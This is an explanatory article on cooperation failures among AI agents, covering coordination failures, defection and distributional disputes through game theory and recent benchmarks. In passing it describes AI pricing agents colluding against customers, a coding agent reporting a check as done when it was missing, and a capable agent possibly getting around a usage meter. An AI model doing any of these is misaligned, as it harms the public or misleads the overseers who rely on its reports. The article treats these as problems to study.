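# Coordination failure, defection and distributional disputes in multi-agent AI systems

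## How a group of AI agents can do worse than it could

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Examples include trading programs in one market, robots that share a warehouse floor, and software assistants that bargain with each other on behalf of different customers. Even when every agent chooses well for itself, the group can end up with a cooperation failure, an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached together.

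Cooperation failures have three main causes. In a coordination failure, the agents would all accept the same good outcome but do not settle on the same plan for reaching it. In defection, an agent departs from the jointly better outcome because it gains by doing so. In a distributional dispute, several agreements would benefit everyone, but the agents rank them differently and may end up with none of them. All three can look the same from outside, such as when a deal never closes or a machine stands idle.

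### Basic concepts

The terms for distinguishing these causes come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The *players* are whoever makes the choices, whether people, firms, states or programs. A player's *strategy* is its plan of action, and its *payoff* is a number that ranks an outcome for that player, with higher numbers being better. Saying that a program prefers one outcome to another means only that the first has a higher payoff for that program.

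A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This condition is demanding because, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, each strategy implicitly takes into account a correct prediction of what the other players will do. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, so checking whether the players missed a better outcome requires a separate test. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes is the *Pareto frontier*.

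An AI agent usually acts on behalf of a person, firm or state, called its *principal*. Dafoe and colleagues separate the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem among several principals whose wishes differ. A perfectly obedient agent solves the vertical problem but may leave the horizontal one unsolved, since ten obedient agents with ten rival principals still have to deal with each other.

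Researchers test groups of agents in *self-play*, which pairs copies of one model or agents trained together, and in *cross-play*, which pairs different models or agents trained separately. Agents that score well in self-play can still do poorly with unfamiliar partners, because copies of one model share habits that other agents may lack.

### Two firms and one computing cluster

Suppose two firms share a cluster of linked computers, and each has an AI agent to run its jobs. Each agent serves its own firm faithfully. The agents choose at the same time and play only once. In the tables below, Firm 1's agent picks the row and Firm 2's agent picks the column. Each cell gives Firm 1's payoff, then Firm 2's.

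In version A, the agents exchange data and must both write it in the same format. Either format serves both firms equally well.

| Version A | Firm 2: first format | Firm 2: second format |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: first format | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1: second format | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matches are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, but two agents that pick at random mismatch half the time and average 0.5 each. Version A can fail only because neither agent knows which of two equally good formats the other will pick.

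In version B, the cluster has a usage limit, and each agent can respect it or exceed it.

| Version B | Firm 2: respect | Firm 2: exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: respect | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Firm 1: exceed | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent respects the limit, exceeding it yields 3 instead of 2. If the other agent exceeds it, exceeding it too yields 1 instead of 0. Exceeding the limit is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it yields more whatever the other player does, and a game with this pattern of payoffs is called a Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome in which both agents exceed the limit is the only Nash equilibrium and also the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal. A Pareto-optimal outcome need not be fair. The 3, 0 outcome qualifies because any change would leave Firm 1 worse off. The agents fail in Version B because each does better by exceeding the limit, even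 if it knows exactly what the other will do.

Version C goes back to the data formats, but now they suit the firms unequally.

| Version C | Firm 2: first format | Firm 2: second format |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: first format | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1: second format | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Again, both matches are Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal, but Firm 1 does better with the first format and Firm 2 with the second. Version C can fail because each agent holds out for the format that suits its own firm, although both firms would do better with either match than with a mismatch. The payoffs alone don't determine which format an impartial judge should choose, because the first gives the larger total (5 against 4) while the second gives the worse-off firm more (2 against 1).

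The versions also differ in how easily the agents can recover from a bad outcome. After a mismatch over formats, either agent would gain by switching alone, and once their formats match, neither has a reason to switch again. After mutual excess in version B, neither agent would gain by switching alone, and even if the two reached mutual restraint, each would have an incentive to abandon it.

### Stein, Snidal and cooperation among states

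Political scientists worked on this distinction well before anyone applied it to AI agents. In the early 1980s they were asking why states, with no government above them, set up international rules. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, argued that states give up independent decisions for two different reasons, and that each requires a different kind of rules. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) repeats the argument with slight changes.

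One reason is what Stein calls a dilemma of common interests, in which states' separate choices lead to an equilibrium that all of them like less than some other outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma is his standard case, and he also includes overgrazed common pasture. Each herder would most like to be the only user, followed by restraint by everyone, then overuse by everyone. The worst outcome for a herder is to hold back while the others do not, which is worse even than ruining the pasture. This is the order 3, 2, 1, 0 of version B. To escape the dilemma, states need what Stein calls collaboration, an agreement that defines cheating and lets each party spot it quickly. His examples are the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided a market among exporters and had an elaborate system for checking compliance.

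The other reason is a dilemma of common aversions, in which there are several equilibria and the states mainly want to avoid missing all of them. They only need to coordinate, which they can do through a convention. In international air traffic control, for example, a pilot and a controller may speak any language they share, but every control centre must have enough English-speakers on duty to direct pilots who do not know the local language. Nobody has to police a rule like this, because a party that breaks it immediately hurts itself.

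Stein then divides common aversions into two kinds. In the first, as in version A, drivers do not care which side of the road they keep to, so long as everyone keeps to the same one. In the second, which is closer to version C, two drivers who reach a crossing together both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. A rule for the crossing can favour one type of driver every time (he imagines Cadillacs going ahead of Volkswagens) or depend on circumstances, such as giving way to the car on the right. He held that coordination gets harder as disagreement over the equilibria grows, but is self-enforcing once the parties have settled on one. A state that breaks such a rule usually does so publicly and at a loss to itself, to push the others towards a different equilibrium, and is seldom cheating in secret.

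Which dilemma the parties face depends on their preferences, which can change. In Stein's example of radio, states at first claimed free frequencies and mostly stayed off one another's, since they all wanted to avoid jammed signals. As the band filled up, some newer states came to regard having no frequency as worse than having a jammed one, because a jam at least left the hope that the other broadcaster would give up. These states called for planned allocation, which Stein counts as collaboration, to replace a convention that in practice favoured the powerful.

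In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) used the same distinction between the two games to argue against the habit of treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He compared the games across different numbers of strategies, rounds and players, and across different distributions of power. He concluded that their basic solutions differ in their consequences for how formal, stable and adaptable international institutions are. He offered the coordination game as a complement to the Prisoner's Dilemma, not a replacement.

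Sorting everything into two boxes left bargaining without a place of its own. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, complained that many scholars had ended up using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of bargaining, when it is really a model of how to enforce a bargain already struck. His definition of a bargaining problem, which he credits to John Nash and Thomas Schelling, fits version C closely: several self-enforcing agreements exist that all parties prefer to no agreement, and the parties rank them differently. (He also objected to the either/or itself, on the ground that most treaties pose a bargaining problem first and an enforcement problem afterwards.)

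### From states to AI agents

Dafoe and colleagues applied this thinking to AI research. They place situations on a scale from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflict, and cooperation is possible everywhere except in pure conflict. If one considers only how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine learning research had nonetheless given a good deal of attention to pure conflict, in games such as chess and Go. By a rough keyword count, 10 to 15 percent of citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics papers.

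Dafoe and colleagues sorted the difficulties by the ability that would overcome them: understanding, communication, commitment or institutions. Their example for communication is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In their table, a shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter, a hare is worth 0, and going after the stag alone is worth -1.2. A hunter should therefore try for the stag only if the chance that the other will join is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. Stein had thought that states in this kind of game need no rules, because they would find the outcome they all like best as soon as they knew each other's preferences. Dafoe and colleagues in effect disagree, and they seem to be right, because two hunters who know each other's payoffs may still both go after hares, which is also an equilibrium.

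*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies these failures. It has two classes for cases where people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents with the same objective, meaning identical preferences over outcomes. Agents on a team that wins or loses together fit this definition, but agents competing for a prize only one can win do not, because their preferences are symmetric rather than identical. Miscoordination is most likely to arise when a single principal deploys several agents on one task. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. In their set-up, the American rules required pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the Indian rules required pulling to the left. The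 two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the researchers created the clash deliberately and used old models, the results can't be used to estimate how often conventions will clash in practice. They do show that two agents can block an emergency vehicle that both are trying to let through, even when each follows a good rule.

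*Conflict* is any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents with mixed motives. It includes war and lawsuits, the depletion of a shared resource when each user gains by taking more, and incompatible demands from parties who could split a resource in several ways. Defection and distributional disputes therefore both count as conflict, although Stastny and colleagues had already distinguished bargaining problems from other mixed-motive games in 2021.

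Set beside Stein's scheme, this produces an odd result:

| Situation | Cause of failure | Stein | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: either format suits both firms | Coordination failure | Common aversions | Miscoordination |
| Version B: exceeding the limit pays | Defection | Common interests | Conflict |
| Version C: each firm has its own favourite format | Distributional dispute | Common aversions | Conflict |

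Both schemes have two main classes, but version C falls into a different class in each. Stein classifies situations by whether an agreement, once made, would hold by itself, as it would in version C. Hammond and colleagues look at whether the agents want the same thing, and in version C they do not. Both distinctions are reasonable, and a situation that is classified differently under each needs its own name.

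Miscoordination also doesn't strictly require "identical" objectives. Hammond and colleagues allow that it can occur where objectives merely overlap a great deal, as with two self-driving cars that would each like to be slightly ahead but would much rather not collide. The Stag Hunt shows why this exception is needed. Both hunters most want to catch the stag, but a hunter left alone with it does worse than the one who went for a hare. Their preferences are therefore not identical, and on the strict wording a failed hunt would count as conflict. Defining coordination failure by whether all the agents would accept the same good outcome correctly classifies a failed hunt as a coordination failure.

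A further class in the report, *collusion*, is cooperation that people do not want. The standard example is sellers' pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, which may serve their principals very well while customers pay more. Stein made the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome is poor for the two prisoners but may be excellent for everybody else, which is why governments break up cartels instead of helping them keep their agreements. Whether a group of agents has failed therefore depends on whose payoffs one counts.

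Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable. If agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, and none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. The remaining failures should mostly be cases where communication is too slow, uses too many resources, or would reveal private data. But conflict and collusion arise from the agents' objectives, and greater capability may make the outcome worse. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

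Hammond and colleagues base this prediction on reasoning about incentives and do not test it by comparing weaker models with stronger ones. They also say that AI could reduce conflict by searching through more possible settlements, monitoring agreements or mediating. In the cluster, the pessimistic half of the prediction covers two different worries. A more capable agent might find a way around the usage meter in version B, or be better at holding out in version C, which has no meter.

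### How loosely the words are used

Many writers use "coordination failure" for any case in which a group does badly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that firms turn productivity gains into more output instead of shorter hours, and that AI developers race instead of slowing down, for the same structural reason. It calls the Prisoner's Dilemma "the canonical coordination failure" and then states that defection dominates in it. That dominance is also one of five conditions in the paper's test for the failures it studies. Version A, the plainest coordination problem, does not meet this condition, because the better format for each agent depends on which one the other picks.

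This does not affect the mathematics, and Dasdan has machine-checked proofs of his numbered results. But the label can mislead readers who know the older usage. In Stein's sense, a coordination problem is solved once everyone knows the rule, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player can still gain by breaking a rule that everyone knows. Dasdan lists difficulty of enforcement among his five conditions.

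Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, stretch the term "miscoordination" beyond the definition they take from Hammond and colleagues, in which agents have shared or aligned objectives. They cite the Prisoner's Dilemma as a classic model of it, and their own examples are mostly about price. They imagine a market in which AI agents negotiate copyright licences for authors and for the companies that want to use their work. In one example, a dozen agents ask for the same work at once, the author's agent raises the price, and the buyers refuse. Nobody gets a licence, although several deals were possible at a moderate price. In another, the seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two.

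Jurcys and Fenwick describe these agents as sharing a broad goal, such as completing as many licences as possible. But the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one, and within the range both would accept, any gain for one is a loss for the other. That makes the failed sale a distributional dispute. The mismatch between three refusals and two is partly a coordination problem, and a common negotiating protocol could remove it. The agents would then negotiate for longer, but they would still disagree about the price.

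## Coordination failure: the agents do not settle on the same plan

The simplest coordination failures occur in pure coordination problems, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) defines as games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have identical interests. Version A of the computing cluster fits this definition because either data format suits both firms equally well.

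### Why reasoning alone does not pick a plan

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. Two agents who cannot communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of choices, 100 win. Each winning pair is a Nash equilibrium, and all 100 have the same payoffs.

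An agent should choose 37 if it expects its partner to choose 37, and 62 if it expects 62. But the partner's choice depends in the same way on what it expects from the agent, and reasoning further about each other's expectations never gives either agent a reason to prefer a particular number. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, because every number has a 1 percent chance of matching the choice of a partner who chooses at random. Two agents can therefore reason correctly and still win only 1 percent of the time.

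Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general solution in 1988, but Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that it gives the same answer however the options are labelled. The hundred numbers differ only in their labels as far as payoffs are concerned, so the solution can't single one out.

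### Focal points and conventions

People often do better than chance at the number game because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. In his best-known example, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each decide where to go to meet. Their choice depends on what the places mean to them, which a table of payoffs does not include.

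Aharon and colleagues describe focal points with a *salience function*, which scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out to a given player. If both players have the same function and one equilibrium scores highest, they both choose it. If their functions differ, each may confidently choose a different one. Whether an option is focal therefore depends on the pair of players, and an option that is focal for two people may not be focal for a person and a program.

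Agents can also settle on the same plan by following a convention. Drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect others to do so, and the philosopher David Lewis used cases like this to explain what a convention is. Dafoe and colleagues note that a self-driving car has to learn the local conventions. They also warn that vocabularies and protocols tend to persist once established, so the first widely used AI agents could lock in a poor convention.

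Aharon and colleagues tested whether language models share focal points with people and with each other. They reused 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their score is the probability that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1. On the Nottingham questions, people trying to match a partner scored 2.18, a group of three Llama models scored 2.50, and a group of two Qwen models scored 2.14. But when the researchers pooled models from different families, people clearly did better on these questions. Models from one family give less varied answers, so their scores as a group overstate how well they would coordinate with models from other families.

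The options in one question were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match a partner's answer chose Florida by a wide margin. The models mostly chose whichever option came first in the list, which helps only if both partners see the same order. When advised to choose the option most unlike the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and matched about as often as people did. Longer reasoning did not help. With its reasoning setting turned up, the open model gpt-oss-120B often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first item in a shuffled list. The theory would predict this, since what the models lack is a shared cue. The main analysis used open models that were well behind the best available in 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

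### Other-play and partners who share no labels

Agents trained by trial and error can develop their own conventions, and self-play encourages this. Treutlein and colleagues imagine robots that must swerve left or right to avoid each other. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from the same run never collide, but robots from separate runs crash half the time.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. The highest possible score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each method and compared the agents' scores with their training partners to their scores with each other.

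| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents trained by ordinary self-play developed private codes. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

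Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced, makes such codes useless during training. Many games have symmetries, which are ways to relabel the actions and states without changing the game, such as swapping the card colours in Hanabi. Let J be the expected joint score, π₁ and π₂ the two agents' strategies, and φ a relabelling chosen at random. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings, so an agent scores well only if its strategy still works when its partner uses different labels.

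Hu and colleagues illustrate the result with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 in training, but they average about 0.11 with separately trained partners because they match one time in nine. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth lever because it is the only one they can distinguish from the others without labels, and they score 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way.

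Twenty members of a board-game club also played Hanabi with the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised scores between agents that had not trained together slightly more than other-play did, when each method was used alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prediction task encouraged agents to act on established facts about the cards.

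Other-play does not help in version A, however. The two formats are perfectly symmetric, so under random relabelling every strategy matches half the time. Treutlein and colleagues prove more generally that several strategies can do equally well by other-play's own measure and still be incompatible with each other. Separate training runs may then produce different ones. They suggest that this explains part of the gap of more than 8 points that remains in Hanabi when other-play is the only addition. A rule for breaking ties would close such gaps, and they prove that other-play with such a rule is optimal. But the designers would have to agree on the rule beforehand, and it would be the kind of arbitrary convention that other-play was meant to avoid. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and lets agents also use what they are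 both attending to as a cue.

Ties are much less serious in a longer game, because agents can form a convention while they play. Treutlein and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Craig Boutilier in which agents choose at random among the best actions until they match. In a repeated version of A, this takes two rounds on average, and the agents can then keep using the format they matched on.

The newest language models can write programs that adapt to a partner in this way. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write strategies that would work with independently made partners. The agents could test a draft only by running it against a copy of itself, and then revise it. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to establish a convention during play, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged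 218 points when paired with programs from separate runs, while agents trained with other-play averaged -11. In a nine-card version of the card game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 and agents trained with other-play averaged 4.8. Some of the programs took complementary roles or predicted how a partner would respond.

These results contradict an earlier finding from 2026 that strategies written by language models coordinate poorly even on simple tasks. The earlier study used older models such as GPT-5.2 and did not let them test and revise their strategies, and these differences may both have contributed to the weaker results. Chirra and colleagues found that more capable models wrote better strategies within their own set-up. This supports a prediction by Hammond and colleagues, who had not compared models, that miscoordination would decline as capability rose. The main scores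 come from pairing programs that the same model wrote in separate runs, which is easier than coordinating with a completely unfamiliar partner, although Chirra and colleagues report that the programs also worked with programs from other model families.

### Taking different roles

Some tasks require agents to do different things. Suppose the cluster has two identical machines, and each agent's job fails if both agents choose the same one. There are again two equally good equilibria. This game is version A with the labels swapped for one player, so the two have the same game-theoretic structure, but they differ a great deal for copies of one model.

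Suppose two copies of an agent receive identical information and each independently chooses the first of two machines with probability p. They choose the same machine with probability p² + (1 − p)², which reaches 1 when both copies always make the same choice. They choose different machines with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Identical reasoning can therefore guarantee success when the copies need to match, but when they need to take different roles, they can do no better than toss coins. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a serial number or a rule about who arrived first.

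*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of problem in about 53,000 games with 13 language models. Two were hosted commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna), and 11 were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Independent copies of a model played a single round without communicating, and each copy knew that its counterpart was the same model. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not be mistaken for coordination.

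Their score compares the agents' joint payoff, a, with three reference points: the best possible joint payoff O, the worst possible W, and the payoff N of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. If a is at least N, the score is (a − N)/(O − N). If a is lower, it is (a − N)/(N − W). A score of +1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the equilibrium baseline, and −1 is the worst outcome. The baseline is easy to reach, since in the two-machine game, with a payoff of 1 for each job that runs, it equals what the agents would get by tossing coins. A score of −0.5 in that game means the copies chose different machines only a quarter of the time, which happens if both favor the same machine and each chooses it with a probability of about 85 percent.

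Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, as in version C, both players want to match but prefer different matches. The open models varied widely. Several, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored above zero when they had to match and below -0.5 when they had to differ. Larger open models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

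Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the negative scores to the lack of any signal that would break the tie between copies. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored high in four games, including the one that required different actions, and two copies with identical information could not have done so well. The copies had different positions, as Player 1 and Player 2 of a payoff table. The stronger model evidently used this difference, while copies of the weaker models chose the same action. The test therefore measured, at least in part, whether a model uses an available tie-breaker.

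Larger groups did worse. In the team games, four to six copies formed two teams, and payoffs depended on how many members of each team chose each action. The best open models stayed above the baseline in most types of game when there were two actions, but nearly all the scores fell below it when there were three. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two strongest models in these games, fell from 0.13 with two actions to -0.12 with three in the team coordination game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the number of possible team combinations makes it hard to form expectations. A team of three has four possible combinations with two actions and ten with three. They left the two hosted models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results cover only small open models.

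Larger groups face the same problem when they share a resource, since some agents must use it while others wait. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of limited capacity. With four agents and two units, agents that tossed coins would overload the system in 31.25 percent of rounds, but groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8 percent and groups of larger models in 72.5 percent.

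Mori and Johnson argue that similar reasoning synchronises the agents' requests, but their measurements suggest that the system is overloaded because each agent requests a unit so often. In a set of runs with three agents, one unit and prompts that described every agent as an optimist, the system was overloaded 89 percent of the time. Each agent requested a unit in about nine rounds out of ten, and the agents' sequences of choices were almost uncorrelated. The comparison of model sizes is also uncertain, because prompts and sources of randomness varied between runs. The game is also only partly a coordination problem, because when capacity is exactly filled, the agents that wait do worse than the agents that are served.

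### The Stag Hunt

In all these games the agents fail because they cannot tell which good plan the others will follow. In the Stag Hunt everyone can see which plan is best, but an agent that follows it alone does badly. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they both go after the stag, a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

| Stag Hunt | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
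|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3. The stag is worth hunting only if p is above 3/4. If each hunter puts p at 70 percent, both will hunt hare, which is the right choice given their beliefs.

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Game theorists call the first *payoff-dominant* because it is better for everyone, and the second *risk-dominant* because hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either (hare yields 3, stag an average of 2). A hunter needs less confidence in the partner when the safe payoff is smaller. If a hare were worth only 1, stag would be the better choice whenever the partner was more than 25 percent likely to hunt it too.

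The definition by Stastny and colleagues requires several Pareto-optimal equilibria. The Stag Hunt has only one, in which both hunt stag, but it is still a coordination failure when the hunters end up with hares. There is no distributional dispute, because both would accept the shared stag. There is also no temptation to defect, because a hunter who switched from stag to hare would see their payoff drop from 4 to 3. Certainty that the partner will cooperate solves the Stag Hunt but not the Prisoner's Dilemma of version B.

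With these payoffs a hunter also has no reason to lie, because one who intends to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Honest announcements should therefore be enough for the hunters to coordinate, as long as the messages arrive intact.

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of up to five copies of a language model play a Stag Hunt that succeeded if enough of them chose stag. Choosing stag earned 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while choosing hare always earned 2. The agents spoke in turn and could see the earlier reports. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the actions it carried out.

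With these payoffs, an agent should hunt stag if it thinks success is at least as likely as failure. If three hunters out of five are enough, each of the others must choose stag with a probability of at least about 39 percent. If all five are needed, that rises to 84 percent. Agents can therefore have too much doubt about each other to attempt a more demanding group task, but not too much to succeed at an easier one.

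In the groups of five that needed three hunters, the success rate fell from 97 percent when the simulator reversed one agent's choice to 12 percent when it reversed four. If the simulator had counted the agents' original choices, the groups with four affected agents would still have succeeded 78 percent of the time, so most of the drop came directly from the reversals. With four agents affected, even a group that unanimously chose stag would end up with one stag hunter and fail. Agents were more likely to choose stag when more of the earlier public reports showed stag. But because the simulator always changed the action along with the report, the experiment did not isolate the effect of false reports. It also included no comparable groups of five without reversals.

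### Two coding agents on one codebase

The agents in these games only have to choose, but agents that write software together also have to understand each other's work and carry out what they have agreed. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features that are compatible but often involve the same parts of the code. Two agents each work on one feature in their own copy of the code and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the agents' changes and run the tests for both features. For comparison, they also give both features to a single agent.

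Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks when they worked in pairs, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but messaging did not significantly change the success rate. It did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. The conflict rate was 29.4 percent when an agent sent a plan in the first turn and 51.5 percent when none did. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents could agree on where each would work but often failed to agree on what the code should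 do. In one case, a pair divided the lines between them but never discussed the values that their two pieces of code had to share.

To find the causes, the researchers read through 50 failed attempts and identified three gaps:

- **Expectation (42 percent):** An agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32 percent):** An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged code.
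- **Communication (26 percent):** The agents did not exchange the information they needed. For example, one asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never received an answer.

These causes are the researchers' interpretation of a small sample. A broken promise alone is not enough to tell whether an agent was unable to keep it or had something to gain by breaking it.

### How much of this is a lack of skill

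The failures that remained in CooperBench when agents could exchange messages were mostly failures to use information or carry out a plan, so the results are limited evidence about equilibrium selection. The agents share a goal and can divide the work in many acceptable ways, so if choosing a plan were the only obstacle, messages should have removed most of it. Messages did help the agents decide who edits which lines, which is the part of the task most like a pure coordination problem. But in the expectation cases the plan had already been stated, and in the commitment cases the agents had often agreed on one. The unanswered question comes closest to a coordination failure in the strict sense, because the two agents never settled on an approach, but it was the least common of the three kinds of failure.

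The comparison with a single agent can't fully separate these explanations. A single agent starts with information about both features, so its advantage comes partly from that information and partly from not having to coordinate.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, varied what the agents knew. In their scenario, two developers independently give instructions to their own agents. For example, one wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, the other wants it in descending order, and both agents replace the same line of code. The requests clash in this way in the harder half of the benchmark, although a solution that satisfies both always exists. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62 percent of these tasks when a single agent had both requests, but only 16 percent when two agents worked unaware of each other.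 On tasks where the two pieces of code only had to fit together, the single agent solved 86 percent and the two agents solved 57 percent.

Telling an agent that it had a peer made no significant difference, and letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They mostly discussed the right topics, but they read messages too late or did not follow through on a design they had agreed on. When they took turns, so that each could build on the other's finished code, they succeeded in about half of the cases. This suggests that working at the same time causes part of the loss. However, taking turns becomes slow with many agents because each has to wait for the others.

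More capable models seem to cope better with larger groups. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four. The success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while that of a small open model dropped from 16.9 to 7.7 percent. Developers can also get very large groups to work on one goal. Chirra and colleagues cite a recent breakthrough by OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, where about 10,000 agents worked together towards a solution. Those agents had a common task from the start, unlike agents whose principals have never heard of each other.

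Better organisation can help even when the model stays the same. *Relic* (2026) describes a system that organises agents as peers without a permanent leader. In a test on 47 CooperBench tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26 tasks, a pair in the standard set-up solved 13, and a Relic pair solved 28. The rise from 13 to 28 shows that the standard pair's failures were not a fixed limit of the model, though the difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that the Relic pair was better than a single agent. On the larger benchmark, Relic pairs solved 79.1 percent of 469 tasks, compared with the 25 percent that Khatua and colleagues had reported for the leading models in January.

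## Defection: not cooperating pays

Better messages and organisation helped pairs of coding agents because both agents were working towards the same merged program. Neither would be enough in version B of the computing cluster, where an agent earns more by exceeding the usage limit even if it understands its partner perfectly.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists define the Prisoner's Dilemma by the order of four payoffs. The highest, called the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperating partner, and the lowest goes to that partner. The full order is:

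temptation > mutual cooperation > mutual defection > being exploited

In version B these payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Definitions often also require mutual cooperation to yield more than taking turns exploiting each other, and here it yields 2 per round against an average of 1.5.

Suppose Firm 1's agent respects the limit with probability p and Firm 2's agent does so with probability q. The expected payoff to Firm 1's agent is 2q + 1 − p, the average of the table's four cells weighted by their probabilities. The agent controls only p, and any increase in p lowers its payoff, so it does best never to respect the limit. This holds for every value of q, so the agent can make this choice without being confused or mistaken about its partner. It also needs no ill will, since Firm 2's payoff does not appear in the formula. An agent that respects the limit lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the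 other's by 2, so both are worse off when neither respects it than when both do.

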